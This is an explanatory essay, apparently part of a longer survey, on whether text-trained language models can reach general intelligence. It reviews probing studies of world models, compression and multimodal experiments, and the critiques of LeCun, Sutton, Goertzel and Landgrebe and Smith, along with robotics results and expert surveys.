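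People also learn much of what they know from language. They know about Cleopatra though nobody alive has seen her, and people who are born blind know a good deal about how things look. The comparison with text-only systems has limits, because a blind person can connect words to touch, sound and movement. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argues that the lack of grounding does not by itself disqualify language models as models of the mind, since researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters to people. She proposes comparing the concepts of ungrounded and grounded systems. If they did not measurably differ, there would be little reason to claim that grounding mattered for those concepts.

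Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, make a stronger claim. They think language may be a key ingredient of general intelligence in both people and machines, because it has two properties:

- **It is compact.** A word such as "seven" captures what seven sheep and seven days have in common, which makes exact quantities easier to reason about.
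- **It is the work of many minds.** Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them easily. Each language has thousands of these ready-made abstractions.

A powerful learner that has to predict language can therefore recover many of the concepts and causes behind it.

An obvious objection is that people can often still reason after losing language, as Musser noted. Brain scans also show that the areas active in reading are mostly inactive when people work with numbers or think about what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may help build an ability that later operates separately. Deaf children who have not learned a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke mostly keep their understanding of other minds, though they have trouble with some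 nonverbal tasks, such as noticing that cherries and bricks are the same colour.

This evidence suggests that language contributes to human reasoning, though deaf children without a sign language also miss a lot of conversation and teaching. It does not show that language is enough by itself, since all these people also had bodies and senses. Lupyan and colleagues point out that the most direct test for machines would compare networks trained on language with networks trained on everything else. They predict that the networks without language would match animals in many ways but do poorly at analogies and at understanding other people's beliefs.

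### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's text-only model Llama 2 internally represents where places are. They gave it the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each name. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts latitude and longitude from the activations, and tested it on places left out of its training.

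A probe can do well because the spelling of a place's name is a clue to its location. A place whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in Japan. Garg (2026) measured this in *How High Is 0.6?* by predicting the same locations from short sequences of letters in each name, without a language model. The table gives R² for both methods, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location.

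| Places | Letters in the name | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

For the world and the United States, Llama 2 clearly had information that was not in the names, and the probes recovered 63–77% of what the letters in the names did not explain. For New York, the results give no good evidence of a map. The places there include individual schools and churches, which few people write about, and many of the names contain a borough or a street number.

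Llama 2 might also have stored only which country each place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16%; random guessing would give 50%. The probe usually placed a withheld country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into ours. If so, Llama 2 has the layout of the places, like the reader who knows only the distances between towns, and the probe's training data link that layout to the globe.

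Garg's method also supports an earlier finding that language models represent whether a statement is true. A probe trained on number comparisons correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false. A program that used only the wording did no better than chance on the same statements.

### Does the network use what a probe finds?

A system can contain information that it doesn't use. A person can work out the time of day from the shadows in a photograph of a street, but the camera did not use the time to take the picture. Similarly, a probe might find latitude in a network that never uses latitude to choose a word. Researchers can test whether a network uses the stored information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units that track location or date and ran some basic tests of this kind, but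 the clearest example comes from a board game.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The training data were only lists of squares, such as "C5, D6", with no rules and no board. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% before training. The network had not simply memorized games, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

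Simple probes recovered the board badly, with at least 20% of squares wrong. A more flexible probe, with a small network of its own, got as few as 1.7% wrong. Flexibility creates another problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes: the probe may have worked out the board itself from a record of the moves. The same flexible probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so training had clearly added something. Li and colleagues then changed the board inside the network:

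1. They ran Othello-GPT on part of a game and used the probe to read the board from its activations.
2. They chose one square to change, for example from a white disc to a black one.
3. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported the changed board. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original.
4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the changed board.

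After the change, the network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have copied these answers from its training data, so it was evidently using the stored board to predict moves.

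*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, then gave a simpler description of that board. Simple probes had failed when trained to classify discs as black or white. They succeed when trained to classify them as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, and changing the model's internal board in these terms also changes the moves it predicts. This coding makes sense because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players. Garg found that a simple probe of this kind is 99% accurate, while a program that tracks who placed each disc but ignores the colour changes is 81% accurate. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), by Yuan and Søgaard, repeated the study with seven language models, including Llama 2, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models'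 features to the board without labelled examples.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, cited the Othello study as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but finds that this does not by itself justify a broader claim of understanding. A system may reason well with one representation and still be unable to build another. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because its whole world is a board of 64 squares, its rules have no exceptions, and the network was trained on 20 million games.

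### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can make accurate predictions without learning a coherent model of what it predicts. Keyon Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The models gave valid routes between new pairs of points nearly every time. Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map that the models' answers implied. It contained streets that do not exist, some passing over others in physically impossible directions.

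Vafa and colleagues exposed the errors by adding detours. When they replaced the chosen turn with another legal one about 1% of the time, the share of valid routes from one model fell from nearly all to roughly two-thirds. A driver with an accurate map would have planned a new route. A model trained on random journeys handled detours better than the one trained on the shortest routes, probably because random journeys include the odd turns that efficient drivers avoid. Text has a similar bias, since people write more about what usually works than about the many ways things can go wrong.

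In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the same group tested how networks use what they know on a new task. They took networks that already made legal Othello moves nearly 100% of the time and gave each a little extra training on arbitrary new questions about positions. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that organized its knowledge around the board should have given such sequences the same answer, but the networks often gave different answers. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result. Choosing a legal move requires only the parts of the board that affect legality, so a network may use the board for that task without relying on it for others.

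Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that fitted them best changed from one set of solar systems to another. A network can evidently predict a sequence well without finding the short law behind it. This weakens any simple argument that a system that predicts well must understand, though no experiment has tested perfect prediction.

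None of these networks was trained on ordinary text. A language model doesn't have to rediscover Newton's law from the positions of planets, because thousands of textbooks contain it, along with explanations and worked examples. In this respect, the orbit experiment supports Lupyan and colleagues' view that language is special. It also suggests that a model may be good at questions for which somebody has written down the right concept, but much less reliable when it has to find the concept itself.

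### Images and sound

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues asked whether models trained mainly on text could predict entirely different kinds of data. Any model that assigns probabilities to the next symbol can also compress a file. A method called arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for symbols to which the model gave higher probability, so better predictions make smaller files.

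For the paper "Language Modeling Is Compression", researchers cut pictures into small greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels, converted the pixels into text characters, and gave them to DeepMind's Chinchilla. They did the same with short clips of speech. Chinchilla had been trained on books, web pages and code.

| Method | Images, % of original size | Speech, % of original size |
|---|---|---|
| PNG, a format for images | 58.5 | 32.2 |
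| FLAC, a format for sound | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 48.0 | 21.0 |

An uncompressed pixel takes 8 bits, so 48% of that is 3.84 bits. This is equivalent to giving the correct shade a probability of about 7% each time, compared with 0.4% for a random guess among 256 shades. The paper's abstract has lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the ranking is the same.

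These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and each test file is one gigabyte, so including the model would make the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original. This rules out Chinchilla as a practical way to save space but does not affect the comparison of predictions.

Chinchilla's predictions improved as it processed more of each sample, without any change to its weights, so it was finding patterns as it went along. In a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar shades. The result therefore probably doesn't show that Chinchilla had learned from books what pictures look like. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger, so training on text doesn't always produce this skill. When Chinchilla had to continue half-finished pictures, the results were incoherent. It had learned a general method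 for finding patterns, which is valuable in a general system, but not much about the visible world.

A retest on sound by Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, gave less favourable results. It included recordings of ordinary quality, which use 16 or 24 bits for each measurement of the sound instead of 8. The paper reports how many times smaller each file became, so higher numbers are better here.

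| Recordings | FLAC | Llama 2, trained on text | Transformer trained on sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, 8-bit | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Beethoven piano sonatas, 8-bit | 1.69 | 1.33 | 7.94 |
| Audiobooks, 16-bit | 1.74 | 1.64 | 2.11 |
| Commercial music, 16-bit | 1.74 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| Commercial music, 24-bit | 1.63 | 1.07 | 1.48 |

Llama 2 compressed audio less effectively than FLAC on 11 of the 12 collections in the main comparison. The exception was the spoken digits, which FLAC made larger. A much smaller transformer trained on sound outperformed Llama 2 on all 12. The transformer design was therefore not the obstacle, and training on text was a poor substitute for training on sound.

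Text seems to be more useful as preparation for learning to see. Developers often build a multimodal model by connecting a trained language model to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and then training the two together. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, varied the text used to train the language model and measured visual ability after the joint training, in more than 100 experiments with models of five sizes.

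The study separates perception, or recognizing what is in a picture, from reasoning about what is there. Visual reasoning came mainly from text that contains a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving as the models were trained on more of it. Perception depended less on any one kind of text and more on the image encoder and the later training with pictures. Descriptions of how things look helped, but a modest amount was enough. A model trained on geometry proofs needs an image encoder to see a triangle, but it can then apply what it learned from the proofs.

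### Which kinds of knowledge text conveys well

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing sets, one from 829 people and the other from about 3,500. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is or how early people learn it. Others measured how strongly people experience something through each sense, or which parts of the body they use with it. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where the team's leader works.

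The models' ratings were closest to human ratings for features unrelated to the senses, less close for sensory features, and least close for movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual features, as one would expect if the missing knowledge comes from sight. But those models differed from the others in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

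Later work suggests that part of the gap is easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which extra training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's judgments. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) investigates how such training works. The ratings are numbers that people wrote down, so the model can improve without seeing or touching anything. Either the text already contained much of the information but the model had not learned to use it this way, or the ratings supplied something that people seldom write. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) treats models as a tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses, since human concepts draw on both.

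The ratings also cover only what people can say about experience. A model may learn that "kick" involves the leg without learning how hard to kick a ball to reach the goal. This skill depends on continuous adjustments that people make without describing them, so it is even less likely to appear in text than the facts that Xu and colleagues tested.

Text best conveys knowledge that many people have already recorded in words, numbers or code. This includes most of mathematics, programming, law and history, as well as the positions of well-known cities. Text conveys local detail badly, which may be why Llama 2 did much worse on New York's schools and churches than on the world's cities. Writers also leave out much that every reader already knows. For example, they mention black sheep disproportionately often because white sheep seem too ordinary to mention. Text also omits most raw measurements,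 such as the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from.

Many practical subjects combine knowledge that can be learned from text with knowledge that comes from direct experience. A model that has read every cookbook can explain why bread dough needs kneading and roughly how long it takes. But cooks are supposed to knead until the dough feels smooth and elastic, and they learn what that means by touching it.

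## Why do some researchers think language models cannot reach general intelligence?

Several prominent researchers expect language models to fall short of general intelligence, however large they become. Yann LeCun thinks the models learn from the wrong kind of data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks they learn in the wrong way, by imitating people. Goertzel thinks their design lacks parts that a general mind needs. All three expect machines to match human intelligence through other methods, but the researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine ever will.

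### LeCun's comparison with a child

LeCun often compares a language model's training text with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Roughly two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain, and LeCun now assumes that each carries one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun estimates that the public text on the internet contains about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or 0.6–0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A person would need about 400,000 years to read it, yet a child has received slightly more data through the eyes alone. He concludes that text cannot be enough for human-level intelligence.

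These figures come from Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese translation of a talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026. In the translation, the child has been awake for 60,000 hours, but there are only about 35,000 hours in four years. LeCun's usual figure of 16,000 does fit his total, and it also appears in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.

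The older figures in this table, which come from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, favour the child much more heavily than the newer ones.

| | 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6–9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Signal from both eyes | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| What a child has seen by age four | About 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
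| Child's data compared with the model's | About 50 times as much | One to two times as much |

The newer estimate for the eyes is probably better. Kristin Koch and colleagues calculated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, which is 2.5 million bytes a second for both eyes. With that figure, the gap in quantity nearly disappears.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the signal is redundant. Text is redundant too. At GPT-3's error of 2.5 bits per token, 30 trillion tokens contain about 9 × 10¹² bytes that the model could not have predicted. The child's data would shrink to the same amount if a good predictor could compress it about twelvefold. According to notes in Le's *Model Distillation* (2025), LeCun answers that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction.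 He is right that pure noise would teach it nothing. But a child who stares at the same ceiling for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns very little, so the total number of bytes doesn't show that vision teaches more than text.

Children born blind are harder for this argument to explain, since they receive almost none of this data and can still grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun told an audience in Paris that for blind children "it's touch". But touch has far fewer nerve fibres than sight, about 230,000 for the whole body by one estimate from 2020. At one byte a second each, they would deliver about 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes in four years, which is less than the training text. Intelligence evidently does not require 10¹⁴ bytes of sensory data. But a blind child has a body and can find out what happens when she pushes something, so the case weakens LeCun's argument about quantity more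 than his view that text is the wrong kind of data.

Children learn language much more efficiently than language models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words by the age of four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, or 190,000 times as many. A model may still match people on tasks with plenty of data, but the inefficiency matters more for a new job or an unusual machine, where there may be only a few examples to learn from.

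### Why video is harder to predict than text

LeCun has a better argument about the form of the data. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) explains that nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but a model can give a probability to every word because the vocabulary is finite. It can't do this for every possible next frame of a video because there are too many. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image with 256 possible shades per pixel has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

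A model that predicts a single picture of what happens next in a video tends to produce a blur. Suppose a ball rolls behind a box and is equally likely to come out on the left or the right. If training penalizes the squared error in each pixel, the best prediction is a half-transparent ball on each side, which never happens. Much of what changes in a video is also unpredictable and unimportant, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, and a model trained to predict these details wastes much of its capacity on them.

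Diffusion models avoid part of this problem. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a sharp picture appears. It can generate one plausible future without listing all the others, so it can show the ball on the left in one video and on the right in the next. The success of video generators that work this way makes it hard to maintain that predicting pixels must fail. LeCun's remaining objection is that generating every detail is a wasteful way to decide what to do. He also argues that cutting images into tokens for a very large language model "doesn't work that well".

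### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. It predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a scene instead of the pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a version at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
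2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the vectors that the encoder would produce for them.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the actual vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the two sets.

If the predicted vector for a block is (0.2, 0.7) and the actual one is (0.5, 0.6), the error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Because the encoder helps determine the prediction target, it can leave out the leaves and keep the path of the ball.

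The same freedom would let the encoder produce the same vector for every video, making prediction perfect but useless. This failure is called collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the weights of the copy in step 4 to a slowly moving average of the encoder's weights, instead of training the copy directly.

To control a robot arm, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and records of the arm's movements. Given the current scene and a possible movement, this predictor predicts the vectors for the resulting scene. A user supplies a picture of the desired result. The program tests 800 random movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the picture, and samples again around them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, and the program plans again from the new camera image.

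Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also tested Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA, as the predictor. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never managed to pick up and place a cup. This supports LeCun's claim about waste, although each success rate comes from few trials and Meta's researchers had to adapt Cosmos themselves. V-JEPA 2 also needed help from the researchers, who gave it pictures of the intermediate stages of the longer tasks and tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that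 worked.

Later versions have removed some of these limits. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor with 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and gave it only a picture of the final result. Its error fell predictably as computation increased, as it does for language models. None of their models could push an object towards a target in simulation until training had used about 10²² operations, so LeCun's method seems to depend on scale too. In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues published *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, which replaced the comparison to the goal picture with a learned estimate of how likely each movement is to lead to the goal. A real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials, up from 60 with the older comparison.

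JEPA is still a long way from general intelligence, since a robot that can place a cup still can't explain a contract. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes two papers from LeCun's circle, one with a formal proof about JEPA and another finding that current world models are brittle. LeCun expects at best to be "on a good path" towards human intelligence within five years, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

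JEPA's results show that a system can learn things from video that help it handle objects, but they do not rule out that language models could learn the same things if given video. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combination set records among models of its size at answering questions about videos.

LeCun also argues that language models can't plan, because they produce one token after another without searching for actions that lead to a goal. He accepts that some systems now generate many answers and use a second network to select the best, but says these are "no longer pure LLMs". That description is fair, but companies do not sell pure language models, so the objection is much less important for them. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, replied in a debate with LeCun that models can solve olympiad problems absent from their training data. He compared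 them to evolution, in which a simple rule, applied often enough, produced complicated abilities. The Decoder reported that Brown saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

### Sutton's objection

LeCun and Sutton agree that a released model learns almost nothing from being used. A person can learn from a mistake at work by the next day, but a model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI companies have outsourced learning to engineers, who choose the data and decide when training stops. They want systems that learn by both observing and acting. Observing is good for finding patterns but has trouble separating causes from coincidences. Acting can separate them but usually takes a very large number of attempts.

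In a September 2025 interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models learn what a person did in a situation, so they can predict what a person would say, but they cannot predict what will happen. He thinks knowledge consists of claims about what an action will lead to, which an agent can check by acting. He also said "there's no ground truth" for a language model because it has no goal, so nothing in its ordinary use makes one reply right and another wrong.

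This argument is partly too strong, because text contains many records of actions and their results, including most of experimental science, and a model that predicts those records has to predict the results. But it cannot check its predictions by acting. A model may have learned from text that dough rises in an hour, but if the dough doesn't rise in a user's cold kitchen, the model's weights do not change.

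Patel mainly replied that imitation gives a model a starting point. A model that has read a lot of mathematics will sometimes solve a problem, and reinforcement learning can then reward the successful attempts. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. The consequences of a mathematical step follow from the rules, so a system can compute them, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. He added that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but always had been in the history of AI because researchers became attached to that approach.

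"The Era of Experience" (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, contains a good counterexample. They predicted that agents would increasingly learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples was AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaProof contains a language model, so in this case imitation prepared a system to learn from experience rather than preventing it from doing so.

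Current language models also learn from experience when reinforcement learning rewards them for writing programs that work. Sutton's description of language models as mimics therefore fits GPT-3 much better than the models of 2026. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilization. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build systems that follow Sutton's ideas.

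Reinforcement learning does not answer the complaint that a language model's weights stay fixed after release. A model can use an error message to correct its next attempt, or read notes it made last week, but neither changes its weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed argue that fixed weights will always be a handicap. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only have a rough model of it, and must keep adjusting that model to the part of the world it is in. They doubt that simulated data can help much, because people have to decide what to simulate. Sutton nonetheless credits language models with about a quarter of intelligence.

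One technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses some of what it learned earlier when it trains on new material. Sutton calls it "totally curable". If he is right, developers could apply the cure to language models. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that learning could also take place in the surrounding software. Alternatively, the developer could retrain the model every few weeks on records of its work. Notes stored by the software may be enough to keep track of a customer's preferences, but they seem less likely to give a model a skill that takes a person months of practice. The complaint is serious for any definition of AGI that includes learning new skills, but it is more about how companies use these models than about what the models could be.

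### Goertzel's later critique

Goertzel returned to the subject in "Generative AI vs. AGI" (2023), after ChatGPT had shown what code and data could do. He acknowledged the models' strengths but argued that their design led them to make up facts, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and tend to write conventionally. He concluded that improving such models step by step would not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computation, but he thought they could form a significant part of an AGI that also used other methods.

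This is more moderate than his 2007 view that Google's approach was a distraction from the real problem. Part of it is also out of date. Language models still make things up, but long chains of reasoning, a clear weakness in 2023, had improved enough by 2026 for them to prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

Goertzel might reply that reinforcement learning, search and proof checkers are the sort of additional methods he had in mind. That would rescue his conclusion, but if everything developers add to a language model counts as another method, no success could refute it. His paper is more useful as a prediction about which additions will be necessary. He favoured a system in which several kinds of program, including logical reasoning and evolutionary search, work on a shared store of knowledge. The developers of the leading models have so far made most of their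 progress without such a system.

### Is AGI mathematically impossible?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a much stronger claim. Their argument has three premises:

1. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, which keeps changing and has no fixed set of possible states.
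3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system, either by writing equations or by training a network on data.

They support the third premise with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have an average of about £13,150, because a few have been very lucky, while the typical player has 52 pence.

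Machine learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because human life is not ergodic, so past data cannot guarantee future performance. They are right that there is no guarantee. Vafa's route-finding models, for example, performed badly when a few detours were added. But the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a system must fail.

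The gamble is not ergodic, yet two multiplications describe it completely and any computer can simulate it. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is simpler than real complex systems, but they still need another reason why no model of those systems can be adequate. They count all of inanimate nature as complex, which would include the atmosphere, yet weather forecasts are useful for several days. A general intelligence would also need only approximate models, as people do.

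The first premise is weak for a different reason. Most definitions of AGI require a machine to perform as well as people, not to reproduce the process in their heads. AlphaZero has no model of how a chess player thinks, yet it plays better chess than any person. Landgrebe and Smith point out that an exact simulation of a brain would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good reply to people who base their case for AGI on simulating a brain, but companies are not trying to simulate one.

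Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the mind is entirely physical, and that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation. So at least one kind of physical system can cope with a changing world without a complete model of it. They could still be right that computers never will, but they would have to identify something that brains do and no program can approximate.

Some researchers who hold this view make one testable prediction, which is that language models will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data. GPT-3 handled such sequences in 2020, when it added three-digit numbers that rarely appeared in its training text.

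The rest of Landgrebe and Smith's essay criticizes the tests that companies use to show progress. OpenAI stopped reporting one popular programming test in February 2026, after it examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Some models could also recite published solutions. These are good reasons to distrust the scores, though some scores may be too low, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith agree that bad tests don't prove their thesis.

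### Robots and cars

The critics' best practical evidence is AI's difficulty with physical tasks. LeCun asks why AI can win medals in mathematics when no robot can do the housework. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load a dishwasher with almost no instruction. A 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of recorded driving and still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere.

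The comparison with the young driver leaves out her 17 years of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Her driving lessons are more like the last stage of a model's training than the whole of it. LeCun would agree, since he thinks she succeeds because she already has a world model. But then the example supports broad pretraining followed by a little practice, which is also how companies make language models.

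Self-driving cars have also done better than LeCun's question suggests. Engineers distinguish Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within certain areas or conditions, from Level 5 cars, which could drive wherever a person can. By 2025 Waymo, owned by Alphabet, was carrying paying passengers in driverless Level 4 cars in several American cities. LeCun replies that these cars depend on extensive engineering specific to driving, including hand-designed world models. If so, they are excellent narrow systems but provide little evidence for or against language models. Waymo's researchers did build an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Google's Gemini in 2024, but it needed too much computation and could process only a few camera images at a time.

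Many leading robotics systems are built on language models. To make a vision-language-action model, developers take a language model that can also process images and train it on recordings of robots so that it produces movements. In 2025, one such model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Text and images help it recognize a plate and identify the sink as the place to put it, and it learns how to move from the recordings.

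Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5 alongside RoboJEPA on a real arm in 2026. The figures show how often each succeeded.

| Task | π0.5, with written instructions | RoboJEPA, with a picture of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 5% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 0% | 50% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 53% | 27% |

The test does not show which approach is better, because the two systems received different instructions and training. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" rarely appears in its robot data. A person who can pick up an object and put it elsewhere can also lift it, so the failure is good evidence for the critics' claim that these skills are brittle. But RoboJEPA was worse at the hardest task, and took several seconds to plan each step on a cluster of computers. Neither system is close to being able to load a dishwasher.

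A shortage of data may explain much of this. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections of recorded robot actions and got 6,692 hours, less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake. People have written trillions of words for others to read, but they had no reason to record the forces in their fingers. Robots could therefore lag behind chatbots even if the same methods would eventually work for both. Critics can reply that a general intelligence should not need a separate large dataset for every kind of skill.

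Some people who work on language models now agree with the critics. In his eighth year of studying them, the computer scientist Louis Castricato began to feel that he was reaching a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Many researchers are combining the approaches instead. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one project that puts JEPA's video features inside a vision-language-action model and another that trains such a model to predict future states. When Hu and colleagues gave their JEPA system typed instructions instead of a picture, its success rate rose from 85% to 94%.

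### How many experts share the doubt?

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported the results of the most widely quoted survey. The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 53% were in North America.

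The survey question was about scaling up what already existed and did not mention language models, but people often shorten the result to the claim that three-quarters of experts think language models cannot lead to AGI. LeCun, who expects to replace language models altogether, could have answered "very unlikely". So could someone who expected AGI to come from a language model with one important new idea, such as a way to keep learning after release.

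The respondents also chose to take part, and few of them worked for the companies that train the largest models. University researchers have less reason to promote those companies' products, but they also have less access to unreleased results. The respondents' answers do show that doubts about scaling were common among AI researchers in early 2025, and not limited to a few famous critics.

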